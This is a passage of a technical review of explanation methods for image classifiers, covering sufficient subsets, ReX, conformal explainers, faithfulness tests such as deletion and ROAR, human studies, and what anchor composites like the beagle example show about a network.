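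That advantage disappears with single pixels. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 of them, and deleting them one at a time would take about 1.3 billion queries. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a faster version for ImageNet that uses the network's gradients to mask many pixels in each step. The resulting subsets still reach the confidence threshold, but they may be larger than those from the original procedure. The faster version also requires access to the network's internals.

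Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from one of their subsets drops the probability below the threshold. This doesn't prove that the subset is as small as possible, because removing two features together might still leave the probability at or above the threshold. They also prove that masking all the subsets at once takes the probability below the threshold. Anchors have no such guarantee of necessity.

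Both proofs concern how a network responds when hidden regions are filled with average values, which in photographs are close to flat grey. Missingness bias can therefore enlarge the subsets. If grey patches push a network towards "crossword puzzle", the procedure measures how much of the flatworm must be visible to overcome that push.

### Confidence or the top label

The methods also use different definitions of preserving a label. The 2021 method structured attention graphs (SAG) searches for sets of patches on a fixed grid and arranges them in a diagram of overlapping explanations. ReX, by Hana Chockler and colleagues, searches for a small set of pixels that produces the same top label.

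| Method | When a set counts as enough | Usual filler | Altered images needed to define this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The top label stays the same in at least 95% of altered images | Other photographs, or each region's mean colour | Many |
| Sufficient input subset | The label's probability reaches a chosen threshold | Average pixel values | One |
| SAG | The label's probability is at least 90% of its original value | Blur | One |
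| ReX | The top label stays the same | One masking colour | One |

In Alibi's worked example, Inception V3 gave "Persian cat" a probability of 0.96. SAG's rule would require a set of patches to reach 0.87. ReX and anchors have no minimum probability, so in principle a set could pass with 0.05 if the other 999 labels all scored lower.

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) object that a confidence threshold can be too permissive. SAG may accept a set of patches even when another label scores higher, and it can produce thousands of explanations for one photograph. They argue that, with a suitable threshold, any combination of patches would be sufficient. They were comparing SAG with their own tool, and the objection applies mainly to low thresholds. If the original probability was 0.96, a set that keeps 90% of it scores at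 least 0.86, so no other label can score higher. If the original was 0.32, as for the guitar, a set can pass with 0.29 while "acoustic guitar" scores higher. SAG's rule is therefore stricter than ReX's for confident predictions, but can be looser for uncertain ones.

ReX first ranks the pixels by responsibility, a measure from the philosophy and mathematics of causation. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of pixels that includes it and counts as a cause of the label. In the beagle example, with each region counted as one unit, the five face regions each have a responsibility of 1 for the network that needs all of them, because covering any one removes the label. For the network that needs only one, each has a responsibility of 1/5, because removing the label requires covering all five. A region that is enough by itself can therefore have a low responsibility.

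Computing responsibility exactly is not feasible for a real photograph. ReX estimates it by dividing the image into parts, discarding those with low responsibility and dividing the rest again. It then adds pixels, from highest to lowest responsibility, until the network returns the original label. The resulting set is sufficient, since ReX has tested it on the network, but it may contain unnecessary pixels because ReX adds pixels in a fixed order.

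Testing one fixed filler makes the result repeatable, but it shows only that the set preserves the label against that masking colour. The set might not preserve it against a street scene. Logic-based methods are stricter and, as Chockler and colleagues note, require the label to stay the same for every possible value of the pixels outside the set. A set that met this requirement would be an anchor with 100% precision for every filler. Those methods need the network written out as a logical formula, so they do not work on a black box. An anchor is a compromise between testing one filler and testing all of them, and its guarantee covers only the collection of photographs that supplied the fillers.

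### A guarantee for a group of photographs

Conformal explainers, an approach from 2025, control how often explanations fail across a group of photographs. They rely on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses earlier cases to set an error rate for new ones.

A simple version could use 99 calibration photographs. For each one, the program ranks the regions by importance and records what share of them it must keep, starting with the most important, before the label is secure. It sorts the 99 shares and takes the 95th smallest, say 40%. For a new photograph, it keeps the top 40% of the regions. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its own required share is equally likely to fall at any place in the order, so the probability that 40% is enough is at least 95%. Nobody has to mark the important regions by hand, because the calibration uses only the network's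 own labels.

This 95% is an average over photographs, while an anchor's 95% is an average over altered versions of one photograph. The conformal guarantee allows five explanations in a hundred to fail, and those failures could all fall in one class, such as beagles. With a fixed filler, the guarantee adds little for a single photograph, because one query shows whether the kept 40% preserved the label. It is more useful when the filler is random and testing one explanation properly would take hundreds of queries, or when someone wants to explain thousands of photographs and limit the share of failures. The guarantee still holds if the ranking is weak, but the program has to keep more of each image, perhaps 90% if the ranking is no better than chance.

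### Several regions that are each enough

A photograph often contains more evidence than a network needs to classify it. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a peacock, which a person could identify from any one of many different parts. They see no reason why a network could not do the same. But an anchor search returns only one set of regions, which readers may mistake for the only basis of the prediction.

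An image can have many sufficient sets. Suppose that a network returns "dog" if any three of six regions are visible. There are 20 sets of three, and each is sufficient but would stop being so if any region were removed from it. If the sets may not overlap, there are at most two, and the procedure of Carter and colleagues would return two. No single region is essential, because at least four must be covered to remove the label. If any 10 of 20 regions were enough, there would be 184,756 such sets. Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the size of the image, and that finding a second one is in general no easier than finding the first.

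The tool MultEX extracts several sufficient regions from a single map of each pixel's estimated responsibility. The user decides how much the regions may overlap. In the clearest example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three regions that were each enough for this label. Two of them include part of the racket, and the network gives the label a probability of about 0.23 for each. The third is part of the player's shorts, for which the probability is 0.25. A program that stopped after one region could have reported only the racket, and its user would have had no reason to suspect that part of the shorts was also enough.

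The example is a good reason to look beyond the first sufficient region, but it does not show that the network would label those shorts a racket in other pictures. All three probabilities are low, and the test used only one masking colour. Pasting the shorts onto other photographs would show whether the label depends on the flat colour around them.

An anchor program can use the same algorithm to look for more anchors. After it finds one, it can replace those regions with filler in every altered image and search the rest, as Carter and colleagues do with their subsets. If a second search of the beagle photograph finds an anchor on the dog's back, the face was enough for the label but not necessary. If the second search finds nothing, the label depended on at least part of the first anchor, given that filler and division into regions.

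## Checking that the explanation is stable, accurate and useful

The output of LIME or an anchor search looks just as definite when a second run would pick different regions. The easiest checks are to repeat the search while changing one thing at a time: first the random seed, then the segmentation, then the filler photographs, and finally the network. Testing whether an explanation is accurate is harder, and testing whether it is useful requires human participants.

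### Repeating the search

A new random seed changes only which altered images the program draws. A LIME explanation fails the stability check if its top five regions change from run to run. This often happened with quickshift on scanned documents and, to a smaller extent, when Lindl and colleagues used generated filler. Drawing more altered images per region usually reduces this variation.

Two different anchors can both be correct, because a photograph may contain several sets of regions that are each enough to produce the label. Suppose one run returns a beagle's face and the next returns its back. Retesting each anchor on 300 new altered images shows whether both are good. If the label stays the same in only 267 (89%) of the images that keep the back, the second run probably accepted that anchor by luck. A partial overlap between two anchors is weak evidence of stability, since two sets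 of three regions drawn at random from 15 share at least one region about 52% of the time.

The next check is to repeat the explanation with another segmentation, such as Felzenszwalb's method in place of SLIC. The regions will not match, so the user has to compare the highlighted pixels. A slightly different outline around the same face is harmless, but a move from the face to the grass is a problem. The user can test whether each area is enough for the prediction by replacing everything outside it. The segmentation does not affect this test, because the same pixels stay visible however the program divided the rest. It does affect the result under Alibi's default, which replaces each outside region with probability one half.

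To check the fillers, the user can split the collection of photographs in two, search for the anchor with one half and test it with the other. If precision drops from 97% to 85%, the anchor is overfitted to the fillers used in the search. A drop that appears only with a different kind of photograph, such as kitchens instead of landscapes, may reflect how the network really behaves, and it limits what the user can claim. Flat colours need the same check, because LIME's rankings agreed little when Jain and colleagues changed the colour.

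### Networks that agree on the answer and differ on the evidence

Retraining a network from a new random start usually gives similar accuracy, but the new network may use different parts of the picture. The first explanation can still be correct for the first network, but it shouldn't be presented as a fact about beagles or about networks of that type.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, by Icaro Re Depaolini and Uri Hasson, examined this problem with networks that predict how authentic a picture looks to people. In the dataset they used, 25 people had rated 2,400 AI-generated images. Re Depaolini and Hasson removed images that were never meant to look real, such as illustrations, and kept 1,367. They froze six existing networks and trained a small add-on for each to predict the average human rating. They trained each add-on ten times, each time with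 new starting values and a new division of the images into training and test sets.

The correlation between predicted and human ratings of authenticity ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Because people disagree about authenticity, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.82, and the best networks achieved roughly 80% of that maximum. But the two VGG networks reached their correlations of 0.54 and 0.56 by predicting image quality, which is closely correlated with authenticity. With quality held constant, their correlations with the human ratings fell to 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks.

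The researchers explained the predictions in three ways. They ran LIME with SLIC regions and 1,200 altered images per picture, they covered small squares one at a time, and they used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's gradients. LIME's maps had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 between retrained versions of the same network, but the Jaccard coefficient for the top 5% of each map was only 0.39 to 0.52, which means that two versions shared roughly 56% to 68% of that top 5%.

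Maps from different networks agreed much less. LIME's maps correlated weakly, and the maps made with small squares had an average correlation near zero. The two VGG networks were the main exception. Grad-CAM's maps showed low to moderate agreement.

Two networks can make the same predictions using different evidence because photographs contain redundant evidence. Suppose that every beagle in a collection shows both its face and its paws, and that one network responds only to faces and another only to paws. They give every photograph the same label, so comparing those labels can't reveal which network uses which feature, but testing both on an altered image that shows only the face can. LIME and anchors depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that also matched on every altered image would get the same explanations, apart from sampling noise. In the authenticity study, image quality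 was the redundant evidence, and a network could match human ratings fairly well without using what people use to judge authenticity.

The study is only a mild test of retraining, because the underlying networks stayed frozen and the ten versions differed only in the add-on. Networks retrained from scratch might well agree less. Some of the disagreement between architectures may also come from LIME, whose linear model explained an average of only 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality, since the ten ResNet152 versions made very similar predictions but ResNet152 was the least accurate of the six networks.

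### Deletion and insertion

The usual tests of accuracy are deletion and insertion. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes them, a deletion test covers the most important parts of the image first and records the network's output for the original label after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important parts first. The score for each test is the area under the curve of these outputs. A good explanation should have a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

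In an invented example, a photograph has five equal regions and the network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.90. Covering the regions one by one in one order lowers the probability to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and the area under the curve of probability against the fraction covered is 0.24. Another order gives 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0, with an area of 0.65. The first order is much better by this test because a smaller area means that the probability fell sooner.

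Both tests rely on the network's outputs for partly covered images, and those outputs are in doubt. If grey patches make a network more likely to predict "jigsaw puzzle", covering any region will lower the probability of "beagle", so a random order of regions will score well. Jain and colleagues saw this in ResNet-50, whether the covered regions were superpixels or squares.

The problem is worse when the explanation and the test use the same filler. LIME will then give high scores to regions that counteract the push towards "jigsaw puzzle", and a deletion test with the same grey patches will confirm those scores. An anchor's precision is a single step of an insertion test, repeated with many fillers. The search selected the anchor for its precision, so high precision isn't independent evidence that the explanation is accurate.

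*AgroVisNet* (2026) tested heat maps for a network that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. On 200 images, the two kinds of heat map had deletion scores of 0.356 and 0.340, while a random order scored 0.225 (lower is better). The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, which leaves plenty of evidence after a compact area is removed. That may be right, but the random order probably scattered its holes, which can do more damage than one solid hole, and the deletion scores can't show which explanation is correct. The paper treats insertion, which favoured the heat maps, as the more informative test. That choice would be more convincing if it had been made before the results were known.

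*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a deliberately wrong explanation called Fake-CAM that outperforms leading methods on existing measures. It also found that different tests often rank methods differently.

Researchers still use these tests widely. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred filler, which reduces the influence of any one filler. The average can still favour a bad explanation if all three fillers reveal the outline of the covered area. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion score directly and then examines the network's hidden computation, because a high score shows only that the kept pixels were enough along one sequence of altered images.

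### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, in every training and test image, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, the unfamiliar look of the altered images should no longer reduce accuracy. If accuracy still drops sharply, the replaced pixels probably contained useful information.

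The researchers first showed how misleading a test without retraining can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the labels had survived in a form the original network could not use.

They also made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which helped to predict the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

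On photographs, several popular methods for scoring pixels did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better. The comparison took a lot of computation because it required 450 networks for ImageNet alone, five for each of 18 methods at each of five levels of removal.

The main objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose a network recognises beagles only by their faces, and an explanation correctly highlights the face. With every face removed from the training images, the new network can learn to use paws and ears, and its accuracy may hardly change.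 ROAR would then give a poor score to a correct explanation. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly objects that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those of a particular network.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; presented at a workshop in 2026) reports another flaw in ROAR. Blurring a heat map can't add any information about the network, yet blurring the maps before the test improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later version of the test meant to reduce the clues that a network gets from the shape of the removed area.

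This seems to happen because blurred maps lead to the removal of solid patches. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using any explanation to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they had removed scattered pixels and 28% when they had removed one random rectangle. Superpixels are also solid patches, so LIME would probably do better on ROAR than a method that scores single pixels, even if LIME described the network less accurately.

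### Fine-tuning once instead of retraining for every method

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep the tested network much closer to the original. They divide each image into a grid, usually of 16 squares, and fine-tune the network once on photographs, half of which have one random square blanked out, so that images with a missing square resemble its training data. They then blank out each square of a test image in turn, record how far the score for the correct label drops, and check whether the explanation ranks the squares in the same order as the drops. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated ranking scores about 0.

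Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and slightly raised its accuracy on complete photographs, from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging square blanked out, accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% afterwards, so part of the original drop occurred because the network was unfamiliar with blanked-out squares. Fine-tuning changed the probability of the correct label by 0.049 on average, whereas the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 differed by 0.133. The fine-tuned network is therefore slightly different from the original, but much closer to it than a network trained from scratch on damaged images would be.

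Of the 23 explanation methods tested, the best one that works on an ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.80 with its own explanations. The older version of the test, without fine-tuning, ranked the methods in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.89) but put a different group at the top. The choice of filler made little difference once the network had been trained on images containing it.

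This test only partly applies to superpixels. It can evaluate a LIME map if the program adds up the map's scores within each square, but it still has to remove squares rather than superpixels. Hesse and colleagues rule out regions that follow an object's outline because the shape of the hole could reveal the label. The test also removes only one square at a time, so it can't show whether an anchor of three regions is enough to keep the prediction when everything else is removed.

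*F-Fidelity* (2024) presents a way to check whether a test of explanations is any good. It randomly damages one explanation method's output by increasing amounts, so the correct ranking of the damaged versions is known beforehand. A sound test should recover that ranking. One can do the same with superpixels by randomly swapping a few regions in a LIME ranking, then swapping more. If the damaged rankings score as well as the original, the test is not measuring accuracy.

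### Can people predict the classifier?

An accurate explanation can still mislead the person reading it, and only a test with people can detect that. *Less is More* (2025) argues that explanations should be evaluated with objective measures rather than human judgment, because an explanation is meant to identify the inputs that influenced a decision. That is reasonable for checking accuracy.

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They made predictions for new cases before and after seeing explanations, and could answer "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. Precision here means the share of their predictions that were correct, leaving out the "I don't know" answers.

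Two tasks used tables of personal data, one about income and one about released prisoners who might be rearrested. On the income data, precision was 54.8% with no explanation, 68.3% with one LIME explanation and 100% with one anchor. On the prisoner data, precision was about 98% with either one LIME explanation or one anchor. A second explanation did not always help. On the income data, it lowered precision to 87.4% for anchors but raised it to 89.9% for LIME.

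The remaining task used a model that answers questions about a picture. The picture stayed the same, and the explanations concerned the words of the question. For one picture in the paper, the anchor was the word "What", because the model answered "dog" to almost any question containing it, including one about a flowchart. Participants predicted the model's answers to 20 questions about each of two pictures.

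| Explanation | Precision, first image | Questions answered | Precision, second image | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 68.4% | 30.8% |
| One LIME explanation | 57.5% | 71.5% | 76.3% | 54.2% |
| One anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

On the first image, LIME made people more willing to answer and slightly less accurate when they did. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all questions that participants answered correctly, which was roughly 30% with an anchor and 41% with LIME. They got about 2% wrong with an anchor and 30% wrong with LIME, and declined to answer the rest. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong prediction has serious consequences, but LIME users made more correct predictions in total. The samples are small because only half of the students saw an anchor for a given image. The 93.0% comes from about 83 confident predictions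 by 13 people.

The result does not automatically apply to superpixel anchors, because no participant saw one. A student can check whether the next question contains the word "What", but a student shown a patch of a beagle's face would have to guess which other faces the network treats the same way.

Studies that did show people explanations of image classifiers have had less encouraging results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) had about 1,150 people use heat maps to learn how a classifier behaved and then predict its answers on new images. The heat maps helped people notice that a classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, but didn't help them predict the errors of an ImageNet classifier.

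Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied a different task in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asking 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether a classifier's label was correct. Heat maps were no more useful than similar photographs from the training set. When telling dog breeds apart, people using heat maps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic scores for the heat maps also correlated poorly with how well people did, which counts against using such scores to predict usefulness.

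In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and people could not reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite a similar result from 2023, in which heat maps from an AI system did not change people's decisions about whether images were real or fake.

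These findings also make ratings of trust hard to interpret. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports that participants, apparently 39, rated heat maps from an improved covering method far higher for trust, satisfaction and understanding than those from the original method. The participants may have been right, but they were rating the maps rather than predicting what the classifier would do. Self-assessment was also unreliable in the anchor study, where two students said they would be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

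None of these studies tested superpixel anchors. A suitable experiment would show one group photographs with the network's labels and anchors, and another group the same photographs with only the labels. Both groups would then predict the network's labels for new photographs, some with the beagle's face hidden and some with only its face in view. If the group that saw the anchors did no better, they would have learned nothing from the anchors that they could apply to new photographs.

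## What the composite images show about the network

An anchor search produces a set of regions and hundreds of composite images. The two papers that introduced anchors print some of these images as evidence of what the network does and does not need. Readers tend to remember the pictures, so this section examines exactly what follows from them.

### The zebra and the beagle

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained why Inception V3 had labelled a photograph "zebra". Their figure shows the photograph with everything outside the anchor greyed out, then several composites in which other pictures fill the grey area. Inception V3 labelled all of these composites "zebra". The researchers concluded that the network could recognise a zebra without its head or all four legs, and that people detect zebras very differently.

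Their 2018 example used the same network and a photograph of a beagle. The anchor consists of parts of the dog. In the composites, these parts appear underwater, in the sky and on a human body, and the network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues call the images "admittedly bizarre" and conclude that attributes people would consider essential for a beagle, such as having legs and not having a human body, are "not quite as essential" to the network.

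"Not quite as essential" is careful wording, and a much weaker claim than "irrelevant". The composites do not show that the network ignores legs and surroundings, though someone who remembers the beagle on a human body could easily come away thinking it does.

### What one composite can prove

If the network labels even one composite without legs "beagle", then legs are not necessary for that label. This is true even if the composite looks unrealistic, because the claim is about the network, not about real dogs. But the composite must have no legs of any kind, and an image of a beagle's face on a human body may still include human legs.

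Composite images can show that one region is sufficient for a label without revealing what else the network uses. Suppose a network adds up points for the visible parts of a dog and returns "beagle" if the total is at least 5. The face is worth 6 points, the body 3 and the legs 2. An anchor search could return the face alone, and every composite containing it would keep the label, even without legs. But if the dog turns its head away, the network needs both the body and the legs to reach 5. Together they are a second sufficient region, which the composites of the face don't reveal.

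The composite also doesn't show how often legs matter in photographs. That depends on how many photographs hide the face, which can't be learned from altered versions of one picture. The result might not carry over to photographs at all, because composites contain seams and odd combinations. This concern is part of the dispute over realism.

The composites leave out the legs and add water, sky and a human body. If the network still gives the same label without the legs, the remaining evidence was enough. Keeping the label in water means that the water did not raise any other label far enough to win, a result that depends on which other labels exist and what the filler photograph contains.

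### Composites chosen for a high probability

Both figures show only successes. This matters little for the zebra, because the anchor's reported precision was about 95%, so twenty random composites would have included one failure on average.

The selection is a more serious problem for the beagle image because an anchor only requires "beagle" to be the top label, which can happen at a probability of 40% or less. In principle, 95 out of 100 composites could keep the label while only ten exceeded 90%, and a figure made from those ten would make the network seem far more confident than it usually was. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many composites exceeded 90%.

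An anchor with 95% precision doesn't guarantee the label in any particular setting. If 3% of the filler photographs show underwater scenes, nearly all the underwater composites could lose the label and the anchor would still reach 95%. An underwater composite that kept the label would then be an exception, but it would look typical in the figure.

Researchers can remedy this with little effort by printing 20 composites drawn at random, with the label and probability under each. At a precision of 95%, all 20 have a 36% chance of keeping the label, so the figure should also include a few composites that lose it. With enough fillers of each type, researchers can also report the precision separately for water, sky, streets and people.

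### A label list full of dogs

The classifier's probabilities compare the labels on its list with one another. It first gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores:

p(beagle) = e^(score of "beagle") / sum of e^(score) over all 1,000 labels

A high probability for "beagle" means that this label scored well above the alternatives, not that the picture shows a good example of a beagle. The list of labels has no entry for a dog with a human body or for "none of these", so "beagle" may be the best label available.

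The alternative labels are an odd selection, with many dog breeds but only three labels for people. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, it is not entirely clear why the organisers chose these 1,000 labels. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which groups similar labels, puts 27 labels for beagles, hounds, pointers, spaniels and setters in one group.

Invented scores illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose the beagle photograph gives "beagle" a score of 10, "basset" 7 and every other label −2, so the probability of "beagle" is 94.7%. Suppose also that adding a human body makes the picture look less like a dog and lowers both dog scores by 2. No label for a human body rises in score, so the probability of "beagle" drops only to 91.3%, still high enough for the published figure. If the filler shows a coral reef instead, and "coral reef" scores 8,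 the two labels "beagle" and "coral reef" tie at about 48%, even though the evidence for a beagle is equally strong in both composites, with a score of 8.

The human body is also less unusual in the network's training images than it might seem. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found at least one human face in 17% of the competition's images, although almost none of the labels are for people. Some of these images show people walking dogs. They are usually labelled with the dog's breed, so training rewards the network for ignoring the person. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with blurred faces, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that faces help little in predicting most labels.

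But some labels on the list could apply to a human body, because people wear clothes. Yang and colleagues count 49 clothing labels, and 59% of the images with those labels contain a face. If the beagle's head sits on a man in a suit, "suit" is a possible answer. Without knowing what the person in the published composite wore, we cannot tell how much the label list contributed to the network's choice of "beagle".

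The number of breeds affects the anchor itself. Ribeiro and colleagues say their anchor shows that the network uses various parts of the dog "to determine its breed", which is a narrower task than recognising a dog. To keep the label "beagle", the anchor must contain whatever separates a beagle from a foxhound. Many hounds have similar legs, so legs may add little to identifying the breed even if the network relies on them to tell a dog from a cat. The anchor may therefore show only what distinguishes beagles from other breeds.

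Reporting the runner-up labels would help distinguish these possibilities. If the runners-up are "basset" and "English foxhound", the network was choosing between breeds. If they are "suit" and "scuba diver", the network was also responding to the filler. A runner-up isn't necessarily wrong, since *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that annotators often accepted several labels for an image, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object.

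A further test is to add up the probabilities of all the dog labels and search for an anchor that keeps this total above the probability of any other label. If the anchor for "dog" is much smaller than the anchor for "beagle", or in a different place, part of the "beagle" anchor was needed only to distinguish the beagle from other breeds.

### Fillers with nothing to compete

A label can compete with "beagle" only if it is on the network's list and the filler contains evidence for it. Plain sky contains very little evidence for any other label. A kitchen is probably a harder test, even if a composite there may look less absurd than one in the sky, because it may contain a microwave, a refrigerator and a dining table, all of which are on the list.

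To check this, a researcher can repeat the test with fillers that each contain one large object the network has a label for, such as a teapot or an accordion. The network should label each filler correctly both before and after grey covers the area where the anchor will go. Without the second check, the anchor might hide the teapot and leave only the table. If the network gives the anchor's label to 95% of composites with empty scenery but only 60% of those with a labelled object, the published claim should be qualified to say that the beagle's parts are enough when the network has labels for little else in the picture.

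A lower figure would not prove that the anchor is weak evidence for a beagle, because the picture would contain two labelled objects and either label could be right. The scores are more informative here than the winning label, because they show whether the score for "beagle" fell or "teapot" overtook it.

### Removing the anchor and keeping the rest

All the published composites keep the anchor and replace everything else. The reverse test replaces the anchor and keeps the rest of the original photograph. For the beagle, this would leave the background and the parts of the body outside the anchor, including any legs.

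If the network still returns "beagle", some of the remaining regions are enough for that label without the anchor, and they may include the legs. If it returns another hound, the rest of the picture probably still shows a dog but no longer identifies the breed. If it returns something unrelated, the researcher needs to try several fillers, because the one covering the anchor may have caused the new label.

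To measure the effect of the legs, the researcher needs pairs of composites that have the same filler and the same other parts of the dog, with the legs kept in one and replaced in the other. The average difference in the score for "beagle" is the effect of the legs under that filler. Probabilities are a poor measure when the face is fully visible, because a probability of 98% can hardly rise. It therefore makes sense to repeat the comparison with half the face covered, when the legs might decide the label. In the invented network, keeping the legs always adds 2 points, but it changes the label only when the other parts score at least 3 and less than 5.

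### Elephants in living rooms and cows on beaches

Other experiments from about the same time also placed objects in unfamiliar settings, and their findings seem to contradict the beagle result. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions in a picture of a living room. An object detector often missed the elephant and in one position labelled it a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and change a chair's label to couch.

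They then measured the effect by moving a pasted object across each of 29 images in small steps. At 20.6% of the positions, the boxes and labels for the original objects no longer matched the earlier ones reasonably well. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5%. Most, but not all, of the disturbance therefore occurred when the pasted object covered an original object.

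One of their examples comes close to a superpixel test. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking out everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label, but also blanking out the other pixels inside the box changed it to "cat". When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The visible part of the cat was the same each time, so whether it was enough for the label "cat" depended on the filler.

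Rosenfeld and colleagues also selected the examples they printed, but they favored the opposite kind of result from the beagle figure. They ranked altered images by how many new kinds of object the detector reported, then printed the most striking changes. They acknowledge that the abrupt edges of pasted objects, and pairings such as elephants with books, may be unlike anything in the training images. But moving an object within its own photograph also caused errors. In one picture, the detector labeled a copied cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television.

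Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, avoided pasting. They open with three photographs of cows that they gave to a commercial labeling service. The service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" wasn't among its top five labels for either picture of cows at the beach. Three photographs are weak evidence, but the main experiment is much larger. They trained an Inception V3, the same architecture as in the beagle example, to identify 15 types of animal in pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest.

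| Pictures | Error at familiar camera locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Errors more than doubled at new locations, even when the researchers cropped the images closely. The photographs are not composites, so seams can't explain the increase. But a new location also changes the lighting and camera angle, and a rectangular crop still includes some background, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of scenery. Researchers still use the collection for this purpose, including in *WildIng* (2026), which studies how well animal classifiers transfer between regions.

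### Separating the background from the pasting

A classifier can mislabel a pasted object because the background doesn't suit it or because the pasting damaged the picture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated these causes in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and pasted each one onto two backgrounds. One background came from another picture of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. The other came from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both versions have seams from the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's content.

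An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the composites with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random background. The 6-point difference between the two kinds of composite is the effect of the background's content. The 14-point drop from the originals to the same-class composites is presumably due to rough cutting, seams and mismatched positions, since the new background still suited the object. Comparing only the originals with the random-background composites would overstate the effect of the background's content as 20 points. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, that effect ranged from 6 to 14 points.

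The same control would improve the beagle example. Besides making the underwater and sky composites, a researcher could paste the anchor onto photographs of other beagles with the dogs removed. If the network keeps the label equally often on both kinds of background, the unusual scenery makes no difference for that anchor.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether any background could make the network return the background's class instead of the object's. At least one did for 87.5% of the objects. They estimated that, for about 35% of the photographs, a network trained on the nine classes needed the background to classify the image correctly. The 35% figure is probably too high, because it comes from comparing originals with random composites and so includes errors caused by pasting.

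The researchers tested whether having many similar labels makes a network rely more on the object, since a lawn in the background doesn't help to tell one dog breed from another. They trained networks on the same images with either 9 broad labels or 144 specific ones. The specific labels reduced the background effect by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. ImageNet's many breeds may therefore make networks trained on it slightly less dependent on backgrounds, but they do not remove the dependence.

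### Larger tests on newer networks

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, extended this work from two kinds of background to a continuous scale. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs with an inpainting model, checked the results by eye, and pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of the empty scenes. They ran 35 models on the resulting 953,862 composites, from ResNet-34 and Inception V3 to BEiT-3 and ConvNeXt V2, both from 2023. The models included a version of CLIP, which is trained on pictures with captions, but no large multimodal language models.

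Bersch and colleagues used the classifiers' representation of the labels to measure how badly an object fits a scene. The last layer of a classifier stores a list of numbers for each label. The distance between two labels is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is small when the lists point in similar directions. They put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked the pasted objects by their distance from the original object.

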